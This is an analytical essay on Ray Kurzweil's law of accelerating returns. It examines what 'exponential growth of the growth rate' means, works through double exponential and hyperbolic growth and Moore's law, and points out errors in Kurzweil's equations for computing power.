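# Can the Rate of Technological Growth Itself Grow Exponentially? The Mathematics of Accelerating Returns and the Dating of the Singularity

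## The claim that growth itself speeds up exponentially, and the terms it uses

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil uses the term "law of accelerating returns" for a pattern he finds throughout the history of technology, and in biological evolution before it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claims that the returns of technology, such as the speed and cost-effectiveness of computer chips, grow exponentially, meaning that they multiply by a constant factor in each unit of time. He also claims that there is "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth". Computing is his main example. He plotted the speed that $1,000 bought, after inflation, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The line bent upward on a scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950,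 every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

The second statement matters because it brings the predicted dates forward. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects the Singularity, a period when technology will change too fast for unaided people to follow, around 2045. Suppose computing power per dollar doubled every year. A trillionfold improvement, about forty doublings, would then take forty years. If the doubling time instead started at one year and halved every decade, the same improvement would take about nineteen years. This halving rate is invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and milder acceleration would save less time. Anyone who accepts the first statement but rejects the second should expect Kurzweil's milestones later than he does.

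### The argument in words

Kurzweil begins with evolution, a term he applies to technology as well as to living things. He argues that in both, the methods produced at one stage are used to create the next. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives computers as the example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand; later engineers use workstations that work out many details of the next machine. Better tools let people make the next tools sooner, and because innovators look for improvements by multiples, the gains multiply one another. Kurzweil infers from this feedback that the speed, cost-effectiveness or general power of a technology rises exponentially.

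That gives the first statement. The second relies on another feedback, in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, contrasts the handful of computer projects of the 1940s with an industry that by then took in more than a trillion dollars a year and had correspondingly large research budgets. More researchers with better tools raise the growth rate, and he concludes that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This inference is weaker than the first. Bigger budgets are a reason for the growth rate to rise, but they don't show that it rises exponentially, or that it rises at all if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

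Kurzweil also answers the usual objection that exponential growth runs out of room, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat once food and space are gone. He agrees that this happens to any single technology. A paradigm, his word for one method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then explosive, then levels off as the method exhausts its potential. By that stage money is already flowing to a successor. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes through the 1950s until, around 1960, they could make them no smaller and still hold the vacuum. By then transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and he treats the long exponential trend as a cascade of S-curves. He grants that matter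 and energy impose physical limits, but he does not expect computing to approach them in this century.

Replacing one paradigm with the next can keep growth going, but it gives no reason for growth to speed up, since a chain of S-curves could just as well produce a constant or lengthening doubling time. The second statement therefore depends entirely on the feedback through resources.

Kurzweil has also changed how widely he applies the second level of growth. In 2001 he applied it to evolutionary processes in general. In 2005 he applied it to information technologies, and listed separately a much slower trend, a doubling every decade in the overall rate of technical innovation. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he explains the law by the first feedback alone and describes the growth of computing power per dollar as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential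 growth at a roughly constant rate. He now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, up from one year in 2001.

### Levels, rates and doubling times

Kurzweil uses "rate" for several different things, so the terms must be defined before the claim can be tested. The level of a growing quantity y, such as a bank balance or the computing power that a dollar buys, is its current amount. Its absolute rate, dy/dt, is the amount it gains per unit of time. Its relative growth rate, g, is the absolute rate divided by the level, as in "5% a year". Its doubling time, ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by g, is how long the quantity would take to double if g stayed constant.

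The table starts with a quantity at a level of 100 that gains 10 a year, and shows three states it might be in when it reaches 200.

| | Level | Absolute rate | Relative growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10 a year | 10% a year | 6.9 years |
| Later, after linear growth | 200 | 10 a year | 5% a year | 13.9 years |
| Later, after exponential growth | 200 | 20 a year | 10% a year | 6.9 years |
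| Later, after accelerating relative growth | 200 | 40 a year | 20% a year | 3.5 years |

Linear growth still adds ten units, but ten units are now a smaller share of the total, so the relative growth rate g has halved. Under exponential growth, the absolute rate doubles along with the level, and g stays constant. For example, a savings account with a fixed 1% interest rate pays out more each year because the balance grows. Kurzweil's second statement requires g itself to rise, which happens only in the bottom row.

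The computer scientist Ed Felten covers the same ground in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He matches growth of 1% a year to a doubling time of about 70 years, and growth of 3% to about 23. He also converts a doubling time of 18 months into growth of 60% a year, which is the gain after a full year of compounding, while the relative growth rate at any instant is 46% a year. This difference matters for computers but hardly matters for national economies, which grow much more slowly.

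In everyday speech, people call several kinds of growth "exponential", but these differ in how their doubling time changes. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In double exponential growth, the relative growth rate rises exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks by a fixed factor each year. In hyperbolic growth, the quantity follows 1/(T − t) raised to some positive power, where t is the time and T is a fixed date. Its doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year and reaches zero at T, when the quantity becomes infinite.

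Suppose two quantities both start with a doubling time of four years. The first grows double exponentially. Its doubling time halves every decade, falling to three months after forty years, but never reaches zero. The second grows hyperbolically. Its doubling time falls by one year every decade, so after forty years the doubling time is zero and the quantity is infinite. For about the first 37 years the hyperbolic quantity has the longer doubling time, so someone with thirty years of data could easily expect the wrong one to become infinite.

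Both are cases of faster-than-exponential growth. The relative growth rate rises without limit, and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. As Felten points out, that alone does not produce an infinity. He also writes that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the human population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. This is a good objection to "virtually nothing", though Christiano agrees that growth rates cannot keep rising for ever.

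Arguments about Kurzweil go wrong when these kinds of growth run together. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth century had achieved about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, that the next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess (Bess, in *Appendix L*) reads this as a process that doubles in fourteen years, again in seven "and so on", and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If each interval were half the one before, the intervals would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's rule is that the absolute rate of progress doubles every decade. On that rule the intervals that follow fourteen and seven are about 4.7, 3.5 and 2.8 years. They go on shrinking, yet their sum has no limit, and so no date arrives at which progress is infinite. (Kurzweil's rounding invites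 the misreading, since his rule yields nearer 24 years' worth of progress in each interval than twenty.)

### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point near which a value exceeds every finite limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. A finite-time singularity, the kind relevant to growth, is a date at which the solution of a growth equation becomes infinite. The capitalized Singularity is a predicted period of history and need not involve any infinity. This use of the word comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of accelerating progress as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines cleverer than people design machines cleverer still. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made "singularity" the usual name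 for such an event. Kurzweil defines his version as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that human life changes irreversibly.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. They include accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the appearance of superhuman intelligence. Another is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which he notes few people, if any, think plausible. He thinks the word still misleads critics into assuming a mathematical infinity and dismissing the whole idea as unphysical.

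Kurzweil wrote in 2001, and again in 2005, that growth rates "remain finite", though extraordinarily large. After the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the idea of a singularity within exponential growth, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives his reasons for expecting growth to stay finite: infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and the trends so far fit a double exponential. These are judgements about physics and data. Whether his assumptions about knowledge and resources keep growth finite is a separate question, which can be answered only by working through the equations.

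The distinction also affects how to date the event. Hyperbolic growth has a built-in date, T, but exponential and double exponential growth do not. Kurzweil concedes to Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, although in *The Singularity Is Near* he writes of a "knee of the curve" at which the trend becomes noticeable. Where the knee appears depends on the scale of the graph. A date for the historical Singularity must therefore come from something other than the shape of an exponential or double exponential curve, such as the moment when a machine of a given price matches the computing power of a human brain.

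### What Moore's law covers

Many people know exponential technology only through Moore's law, which is a much narrower claim than Kurzweil's. Gordon Moore published an article on integrated circuits in April 1965, while directing research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reproduces the central passage. Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He expected this pace to continue in the short term, "if not to increase", and saw no reason to think it would not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore, by then at Intel, slowed his forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years.

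Moore forecast only the number of components on a chip, not the speed of computers, the price of a calculation, software, or any machine built before the integrated circuit. Nor did he forecast a rising relative growth rate. A constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth, and his 1975 revision halved the relative rate. Later versions of the law are looser. Felten, for example, states it as a doubling of speed and capacity every 18 months. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, finds its reputation as a "stable ruler" for industry oddly at odds with its actual performance.

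Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the calculations per second that a fixed sum of inflation-adjusted money buys. This measure includes gains that a transistor count misses, such as those from parallel processing and from caching data close to the processor. He treats Moore's law as the fifth in a series of S-curves, and in 2001 he expected it to end no later than 2019 without ending the growth of computing. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) reposts his 2005 review of Kurzweil, in which he calls Moore's law the key to the claim that machines will first equal and then surpass the human mind. This is too narrow an account of Kurzweil's argument, but a fairer one of the evidence he had at the time. The successors he named, such as carbon nanotube circuits, were still in laboratories, and his case for growth beyond the integrated circuit rested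 on four earlier transitions between computing technologies.

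## When both statements can be true

In October 2005 the economist Arnold Kling inferred from Kurzweil's claim that the rate of technological innovation doubles every decade that productivity growth would double every decade too, from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 to 7% in the next and 14% in the one after. Readers of the blog Econlib (2005) offered other interpretations the same day. One of them, Ivan Kirigin, drew up a table in which the gain doubles each decade (1, 2, 4, 8), so that the total runs 1, 3, 7, 15. Starting from the same 3.5%, productivity rises about sevenfold between 2005 and 2025 on Kling's interpretation and less than threefold on Kirigin's.

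Both men understood exponential growth, but they disagreed about what "rate" means. Depending on its meaning, Kurzweil's two claims, that returns grow exponentially and that their rate does too, are equivalent, contradictory, or compatible under some further condition.

### If the rate is the amount gained each year

Suppose a quantity grows exponentially from a starting level y₀, so that y = y₀e^(gt) with g constant. Its absolute rate is the derivative:

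dy/dt = g·y₀e^(gt) = gy

When the level of technology grows exponentially, its absolute rate of growth is the level multiplied by a constant, so the rate also grows exponentially, with the same doubling time. If computing power in successive years is 1, 2, 4 and 8, the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4. The claim about the rate therefore follows from the claim about the level, and it doesn't make any predicted date earlier.

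Conversely, if the absolute rate grows exponentially, the level does too, except for an added constant. Kirigin's totals are each one less than a power of two, so they rise by factors of 3, 2.33 and 2.14, approaching 2. The relative growth rate therefore falls, even though the gains double every decade.

Kurzweil uses "rate" in this sense when he writes about technology as a whole. In his 2001 list of principles, he writes that the rate of progress increases exponentially and calls the exponential rise of returns a "correlate" of that. A few lines later, he writes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which is a different and much stronger claim.

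### If the rate is the percentage gained each year

Now let the relative growth rate rise exponentially, g = g₀e^(kt), where g₀ is its starting value and k is the speed at which g itself grows. By definition dy/dt = gy, which means that the natural logarithm of y rises by g per unit of time. Adding up those gains from time 0 to time t gives

ln(y/y₀) = (g₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)

and therefore

y = y₀·exp[(g₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

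If the growth rate g of a quantity y itself grows exponentially, y grows double exponentially, with one exponential inside the exponent of another. Strictly exponential growth requires a constant g, so y and g cannot both grow exponentially in the strict sense. Both statements can be true only if "exponentially" means "at least exponentially". Kurzweil allows this reading when he writes in 2001 that technology advances "(at least) exponentially", and he clearly intends it for computing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* defines a doubly exponential process as one whose exponent is itself growing exponentially, and derives it from equations in which spending on computing rises along with computing power.

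A growth rate can keep rising without rising exponentially. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the level would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would eventually overtake every exponential but fall behind every double exponential.

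Kurzweil's own fit to his twentieth-century machines shows how gentle the bend can be. In his formula, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys are 10 raised to the power

6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The relative growth rate in this formula rises by about 1.2% of itself each year, from 17% a year in 1900 to 31% in 1950 and 57% in 2000. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years to 2.2 and then to 1.2.

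Nobody could tell such a curve from a plain exponential over a couple of decades, but over a century the difference is obvious. Between 1900 and 1920 the formula multiplies computing power per dollar by 46. A plain exponential drawn through the first and last points is at most 12% too high in between, and two machines on sale in the same year might differ by more than that. Over the first forty years, a plain exponential drawn the same way is 70% too high at the midpoint. Over the whole century, it is about 137 times too high in 1950.

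A forecast that kept the formula's growth rate for 2000 constant would be only about 31% below the formula's own estimate for 2010, so ten years of new data would hardly separate the two. By 2050, the formula gives 54,000 times as much computing power per dollar as the constant-rate forecast, which would not reach the formula's 2050 level until about 2069.

### If the rate is a return on investment

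Investors use "return" for what an investment pays, and "rate of return" for that payment divided by the sum invested. Kurzweil instead uses "returns" for outputs such as speed and cost-effectiveness. But the investment sense is common in discussions of self-improving machines. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, names the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power comes from using thinking power to improve computers, algorithms or brains.

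In this sense, both claims can be true of the same enterprise even though they have different meanings. Let K be the capital invested, r the yearly rate of return and R the yearly return, so that R = rK. Suppose R grows at a constant relative rate g, as the first claim requires, while r grows at a constant relative rate a. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so K must grow at g − a.

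If reinvestment is the only source of new capital, and investors put back a share s of the return, then K grows by sR a year. Its relative growth rate is sR/K, which equals sr. Setting this equal to g − a gives

s = (g − a)/r

Since r rises exponentially and g − a is constant, the reinvested share must fall exponentially. (This assumes that g is larger than a. If the two were equal, nobody would reinvest anything, and the whole increase would come from the improving rate of return.)

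For example, suppose the rate of return starts at 20% a year and grows by 2% of itself each year, while the total yearly return grows by 10% a year. Investors must reinvest 40% of the return at first, 20% after about 35 years and 10% after about 69 years, when the total yearly return is about a thousand times what it was at the start.

If they keep reinvesting 40% instead, capital grows by 8% a year at first, then by 16%, then by 32%. K then follows the double exponential from the previous section, with sr in place of g, and R is doubly exponential too. After 69 years the yearly return has risen about 650,000-fold.

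So returns and the rate of return can both grow exponentially only if investors reinvest an ever smaller share as investing becomes more rewarding. That could happen if, for instance, the owners came to prefer spending their income. But it would be strange to assume this as a law, and it fits badly with Kurzweil's argument that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Total investment can grow while the share falls, as in the example, but his argument gives no reason for the share to fall at exactly the speed required.

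### If the two claims use different scales

If y grows exponentially, then e^y grows doubly exponentially. Kurzweil's two claims could therefore both be true if they refer to different measures of the same technology.

The same improvement in chess programs is linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by odds. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to win 64% of the points in a match, which is odds of about 1.78 to 1, and each additional 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78 again. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten puts the historical improvement of chess programs at about 50 points a year. At that rate, programs' ratings rise by 1,500 points over thirty years, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent double every 2.4 years and end up about 5,600 times higher.

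Moving from odds to ratings means taking a logarithm, and doing so changes the kind of growth:

| Growth of a quantity | Growth of its logarithm |
|---|---|
| Linear | Slower than linear |
| Exponential | Linear |
| Double exponential | Exponential |
| Hyperbolic, infinite at date T | Infinite at the same date T |

People plot growth with a logarithmic vertical axis because exponential growth then becomes a straight line and its apparent take-off disappears. Kevin Kelly makes this point against Kurzweil on his site The Technium, though he calls the graph "log-log". A log-log graph has a logarithmic time axis as well, so an exponential would still bend upward on it, and the straight lines would be powers of time. Kurzweil's plot of computers still curved with only the vertical axis logarithmic, and he described the curve as another exponential. That description implies that the logarithm of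 computing power grew exponentially, which is double exponential growth.

Almost any steady improvement is doubly exponential on some scale. In chess, exponentiating the odds once more gives such a scale, but it has no known use. The claim about accelerating growth is therefore meaningful only if there is an independent reason to prefer one scale.

For chess, Felten prefers Elo ratings. Chess officials adopted them long before anyone argued about the Singularity, and the US Chess Federation sets its classes of player 200 points apart. Ord points out that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in a statistical model where the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. On that view, the exponential description is at least as natural. Sami Liedes, commenting on Felten's post, argued that the only facts are about which player is better, so any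 number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess but not for tasks such as image recognition, where the share of errors is an obvious measure.

Computing power per dollar has a less arbitrary scale than any of these. We can count calculations, and two identical machines do twice as many as one. There is no similar way to add up two chess players, or two intelligences. The choice of scale is therefore a minor problem for Kurzweil's hardware claim and a serious one for any claim that intelligence grows exponentially.

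If a measure has a ceiling or a finite-time singularity, so does its logarithm. Felten cites research by Ken Regan which suggests that perfect chess play corresponds to a rating of about 3600; the best programs in 2018 were rated 3400 to 3500. Once the rating stops rising, the odds of winning stop rising too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that if a quantity passes every limit by some date, its logarithm also passes every limit by the same date. But a measure can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not.

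Kurzweil comes close to a two-scale version. His 2005 appendix describes each independent innovation as adding to knowledge but multiplying computing power. Suppose every innovation makes computers 10% better, and the total number of innovations doubles each decade from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. Knowledge, counted in innovations, grows exponentially. Computing power rises to 2.6 times its starting level, then 6.7, 45 and 2,048 times, which is doubly exponential. Both claims are true here, one of knowledge and the other of computing power. The mechanism connecting them is intelligible, but it depends on later innovations giving the same percentage gain as early ones. Kurzweil's equations instead make computing power proportional to knowledge, an assumption he calls conservative.

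### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted numbers are about progress in general. He wrote in 2001 that because the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will see on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000, and a hundred years' worth will take only 25 years. Kurzweil (2020) repeats these figures in *Celebrating*, a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*.

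Both statements are true if one counts in ten-year steps and credits each whole decade with the pace reached at its end. The first decade then contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. The first 25 years contribute 20 + 40 + half of 80, which is 100.

The method exaggerates, since the pace reaches its end-of-decade value only at the end of the decade. If the pace rises smoothly as 2^(t/10), the progress made after t years is

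(10/ln 2)(2^(t/10) − 1)

That gives about 14,800 years of progress in the century, 67 of them in the first 25 years. The first hundred years' worth would take about 30 years.

A smooth curve steep enough to produce 100 years of progress by 2025 would produce about 120,000 by 2100, far more than Kurzweil's 20,000, and more still if its growth rate were rising. He very likely added up decades instead. Jim Fehlinger (2000) noticed part of this in a mailing-list post, *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He fitted a smooth exponential to the 20,000 years and got a pace growing by 7.25% a year. His curve reaches 71 years of progress by 2025, 504 by 2050 and 19,420 by 2100, with more than half of the total falling in the 2090s.

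This barely weakens Kurzweil's case, because 14,800 is still an enormous number. His statement that the twenty-first century will bring roughly a thousand times as much change as the twentieth holds with either method, since ten doublings are a factor of 1,024. But the check shows that these forecasts need only a single exponential. In them, the absolute rate of progress doubles every decade, so accumulated progress also grows exponentially, without any rise in the relative growth rate.

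One of Kurzweil's figures is an exception. In 2001 he put the whole twentieth century at about 25 years of progress at the pace of 2000. If the pace had always doubled every decade, even the generous ten-year steps would give only 20 years for all of history, which matches the figure he gave in 2005. To get 25, the pace must have doubled more slowly in the past, about every 18 years on average over the century. Kurzweil does add, in parentheses, that the acceleration is itself speeding up.

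Extending the curve into the past raises a different problem. The 20,000-year figure circulated among bloggers in October 2002, when *Ray Kurzweil* (Shelton, 2002) passed on Dan Gillmor's account of a Kurzweil talk. In CITP's *How Much Progress?*, Felten admits that the figure sounded roughly plausible to him at first. He then calculated that it implied growth of 7% a year, a doubling every ten years. In any exponential, each doubling period adds as much as all earlier time. Humanity would therefore have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992, and Felten concludes that Kurzweil must be "wildly wrong".

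The strength of this objection depends on what "progress" means. Felten assumes it involves knowledge, understanding or well-being. The result is absurd for well-being but would be unremarkable for the number of transistors ever made. Slower doubling in the past would weaken the objection but not remove it, because with Kurzweil's doubling time of 25 years, the 1990s would still account for more than a quarter of the century's progress.

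Fehlinger objected to measuring progress in "years of progress at today's rate." On his curve, the forty years from 2000 to 2040 bring 237 years of progress at the pace of 2000. But the curve has the same shape everywhere, so the forty years from 1960 to 2000 also brought 237 years of progress at the pace of 1960, and people who lived through them did not find them so astonishing. He recalled that in 1956 the novelist Robert Heinlein imagined household robots by 1970. By 2000 the world had made more than 300 years of progress at the 1956 pace, and those robots still did not exist. The unit is therefore a poor guide to when any particular machine will exist.

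Bess misreads the intervals of fourteen and seven years as the start of a series that keeps halving. On that reading, after fifteen rounds, or about 27 years, the technological change of the entire twentieth century would fit into about eight hours.

On Kurzweil's actual rule, with a pace that doubles every calendar decade, the time needed to complete n blocks of twenty years' progress each is

10·log₂(1 + 2n·ln 2)

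The first block takes 12.5 years, the second 6.6 and the third 4.5. The fifteenth takes about eleven months and ends about 44 years after the start. The total time grows logarithmically with the number of blocks, so it has no upper limit. Bess's eight-hour century arrives under Kurzweil's rule, but only after about 145 years of unbroken doubling. This correction doesn't affect Bess's other point, that real exponentials exhaust their fuel as a nuclear chain reaction does.

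### Felten's objection to faster-than-exponential growth

In the second post of his series for Princeton's CITP, Felten too quickly treats faster-than-exponential growth as ruled out and moves on to exponential growth as "the obvious hypothesis". His first post argued mainly against a growth rate that becomes infinite, but under double exponential growth the rate stays finite at every date. His only argument against double exponential growth is the generalisation that virtually nothing grows so fast, and Christiano's population figures are a counterexample.

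The objection is to a rising relative growth rate, so it applies to Kurzweil's claim about computing power and to the case of an investor who reinvests a constant share at an exponentially rising rate of return. If the objection is sound, price-performance cannot keep following Kurzweil's fitted formula. It does not apply to the claim of 20,000 years of progress, which requires only ordinary exponential growth.

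Felten separately argues that ordinary exponential growth need not amount to an explosion. A savings account at 1% grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Computing power has risen roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, and he thinks this was a big deal but did not change the nature of human existence, because people value computing for what they can do with it and each further doubling helps them less. A growth curve for hardware cannot settle this dispute, because it does not measure how much a doubling is worth to people.

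## Kurzweil's equations for the growth of computing power

Kurzweil turned his argument about feedback into equations twice, in a sidebar to the 2001 essay and again in the 2005 appendix. Both versions relate computing power per dollar, V, to the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, W. He calls V the velocity of computation and measures it in calculations per second per unit of cost. He gives W no unit, which doesn't matter at first but becomes a problem later.

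Each time, he begins with a model that produces ordinary exponential growth. He then adds rising expenditure on computing, which makes the growth accelerate.

### Exponential growth from knowledge alone

The basic model has two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The constant c₁ is the computing power per dollar that a unit of knowledge yields, and c₂ is the knowledge that a unit of computing power adds each year. Putting the first equation into the second gives

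dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge therefore has a constant relative growth rate, c₁c₂, and the solution is

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at time zero. V is c₁ times W, so it grows at the same rate. If c₁c₂ were 0.35 a year, both would double about every two years. In 2001 Kurzweil called this result a "regular Moore's Law".

These equations leave out human researchers and make the growth of knowledge depend only on computing power. That is an odd description of the early twentieth century, when computing meant mechanical calculators. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) included people by writing dW/dt = 1 + V, where the 1 is a steady human contribution that computers gradually overtake.

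Kurzweil calls V = c₁W conservative because innovations usually multiply computing power, as in the earlier example of 10% improvements. Moravec also considered the case where each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, which makes V proportional to e^W. He found that people working at a steady pace without help from computers would then produce exponential growth in V. But once computers produced the knowledge themselves, V would become infinite at a finite date.

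He thought e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. Yet the infinity remained when he tried weaker relationships between V and W, such as e raised to the square root of W. It disappeared only when he made V proportional to W, as Kurzweil does.

So V = c₁W is conservative about speed, but it also keeps growth finite in Kurzweil's model. If he treats it as a cautious lower limit, he cannot also use it to show that growth never becomes infinite.

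### Adding growth in spending

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the resources spent on computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Here c₃ is spending at time zero and c₄ is its relative growth rate. Knowledge now grows in proportion to the total computing power in use, which is the money spent multiplied by the power each dollar buys:

dW/dt = c₂NV

Substituting for N and V gives

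dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)·W

Dividing both sides by W leaves the relative growth rate of knowledge on the left:

g = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)

The growth rate itself therefore grows exponentially, and W must be doubly exponential. Adding up g over time, as in the earlier calculation for a rising percentage, gives the full solution:

W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the same solution without the −1. That is also correct, but W₀ is then the level that knowledge approaches as one follows the curve further into the past, rather than the knowledge at time zero.

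All the acceleration in this model comes from spending. The growth rate g is proportional to spending N, so it doubles whenever N doubles. If spending stayed constant, g would too, and growth would be merely exponential. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore follows from his assumption that spending grows exponentially, but nothing in the equations justifies that assumption.

Kurzweil explains the exponential growth in spending by saying that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow exponentially. But then spending should depend on knowledge, whereas in his equations it depends only on the date. Sandberg raises this objection and points out that if knowledge increased spending at all, the model would produce a finite-time singularity.

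### The wrong solution in the 2001 essay

The 2001 sidebar makes the same assumptions about V, W and N, but Kurzweil gives a different solution. Apart from constant factors in front, it is

(C₃^(C₆t))^(C₇t)

He calls this a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, at a rate of its own. It is not one. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents: (2³)² is 2⁶, or 64, while 2 raised to the power 3² is 2⁹, or 512. The formula therefore simplifies to

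C₃^(C₆C₇t²)

and its relative growth rate is

g = 2C₆C₇·ln(C₃)·t

This rate rises by the same amount each year, as in Ord's example of monthly growth rising from 10% to 20% to 30%, so growth accelerates, but not as fast as a double exponential. In a double exponential, time must appear in the exponent of an exponent, as in C₃^(C₆^(C₇t)). Kurzweil may have misplaced the brackets.

The formula also does not satisfy his own equations. It gives a growth rate of zero at t = 0, but under his assumptions knowledge is already growing then, because N and V are both positive. The formula would be correct if spending started at zero and rose by a fixed amount each year.

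The table shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that computing power per dollar starts with a doubling time of two and a half years. In the middle column, the growth rate doubles over the first decade and then keeps rising by the same amount every decade, as in the 2001 formula with its clock started ten years earlier. In the last column, the growth rate doubles every decade, as it would in Kurzweil's model if spending did. (These figures are invented to make the arithmetic simple.)

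| Years from the start | Constant growth rate | Growth rate rising linearly | Growth rate rising exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 16 | 64 | 55 |
| 20 | 256 | 65,536 | 163,000 |
| 30 | 4,096 | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |

The linear case is slightly ahead after ten years, because its growth rate rises faster early in the decade, but after thirty years it is behind by a factor of more than a thousand.

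Sandberg repeats the mistake in his 2010 survey, where he restates the spending model and gives its "double exponential solution" as exp(Ct²), the 2001 formula in simpler notation. Later in the survey he applies the term correctly to exp(e^t − 1). *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of eight centuries of improvement in small arms, distinguishes the two kinds of growth. It lists exp[θ₂(t − θ₁)²] as a "quadratic exponential" and separately tests a true double exponential, which it attributes to Kurzweil's 2001 essay.

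The sidebar also has a smaller error. Kurzweil writes knowledge as a constant times the sum of all computing power from time 0 to time t. Read literally, this means that the world starts with no knowledge and therefore no computing power, so it never gains either. The 2005 version avoids the problem by starting with some knowledge, W₀.

Neither error affects the 2001 graph of computing power. Kurzweil drew it from another formula in the same sidebar, a double exponential that he fitted to data.

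### Acceleration from a network effect

The 2005 appendix has another derivation of double exponential growth, this time without any spending. It starts from

dW/dt = W + W·ln W

Dividing by W gives g = 1 + ln W. Each doubling of knowledge adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the logarithm, so each doubling raises the growth rate by the same amount. Faster growth then makes the next doubling come sooner. More precisely, ln W increases by g per unit of time, so g does too:

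dg/dt = g

The growth rate therefore grows exponentially, as g = Ce^t, where C is 1 plus the logarithm of the starting knowledge. Since ln W is g − 1, the exact solution is

W = exp(Ce^t − 1)

The solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* is exp(e^t). Its derivative is e^t·W, which equals W·ln W, so it solves the equation with the first W left out. If knowledge starts at 1, then C is also 1, and the correct solution is exp(e^t − 1), which Moravec (2003) had published in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* two years before the appendix came out. The printed formula is therefore too high by a factor of e, about 2.7, at every date. The error does not affect Kurzweil's conclusion, because both formulas are doubly exponential.

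The missing unit for W is a bigger problem. Suppose one person measures knowledge in units a thousand times smaller than another person's. The first person's W is a thousand times larger, so ln W is larger by 6.9, and the equation gives a much higher growth rate for the same knowledge. A growth rate cannot depend on such a choice. The usual remedy is to add constants:

dW/dt = aW + bW·ln W

A change of unit then changes a but not the growth rate. Growth is still doubly exponential if g starts above zero, and g now grows at the relative rate b. But we can't use the equation to calculate how fast growth accelerates without measuring b, and Kurzweil does not estimate b.

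Kurzweil justifies the term W·ln W by comparing knowledge to a network. He argues that if the internet has n users, its value to each of them is proportional to log n, so its total value is proportional to n·log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the total value is proportional to n², which makes the value to each user proportional to n. Kurzweil thinks this is too high, since the internet becomes more valuable to him when it doubles in size, but not twice as valuable.

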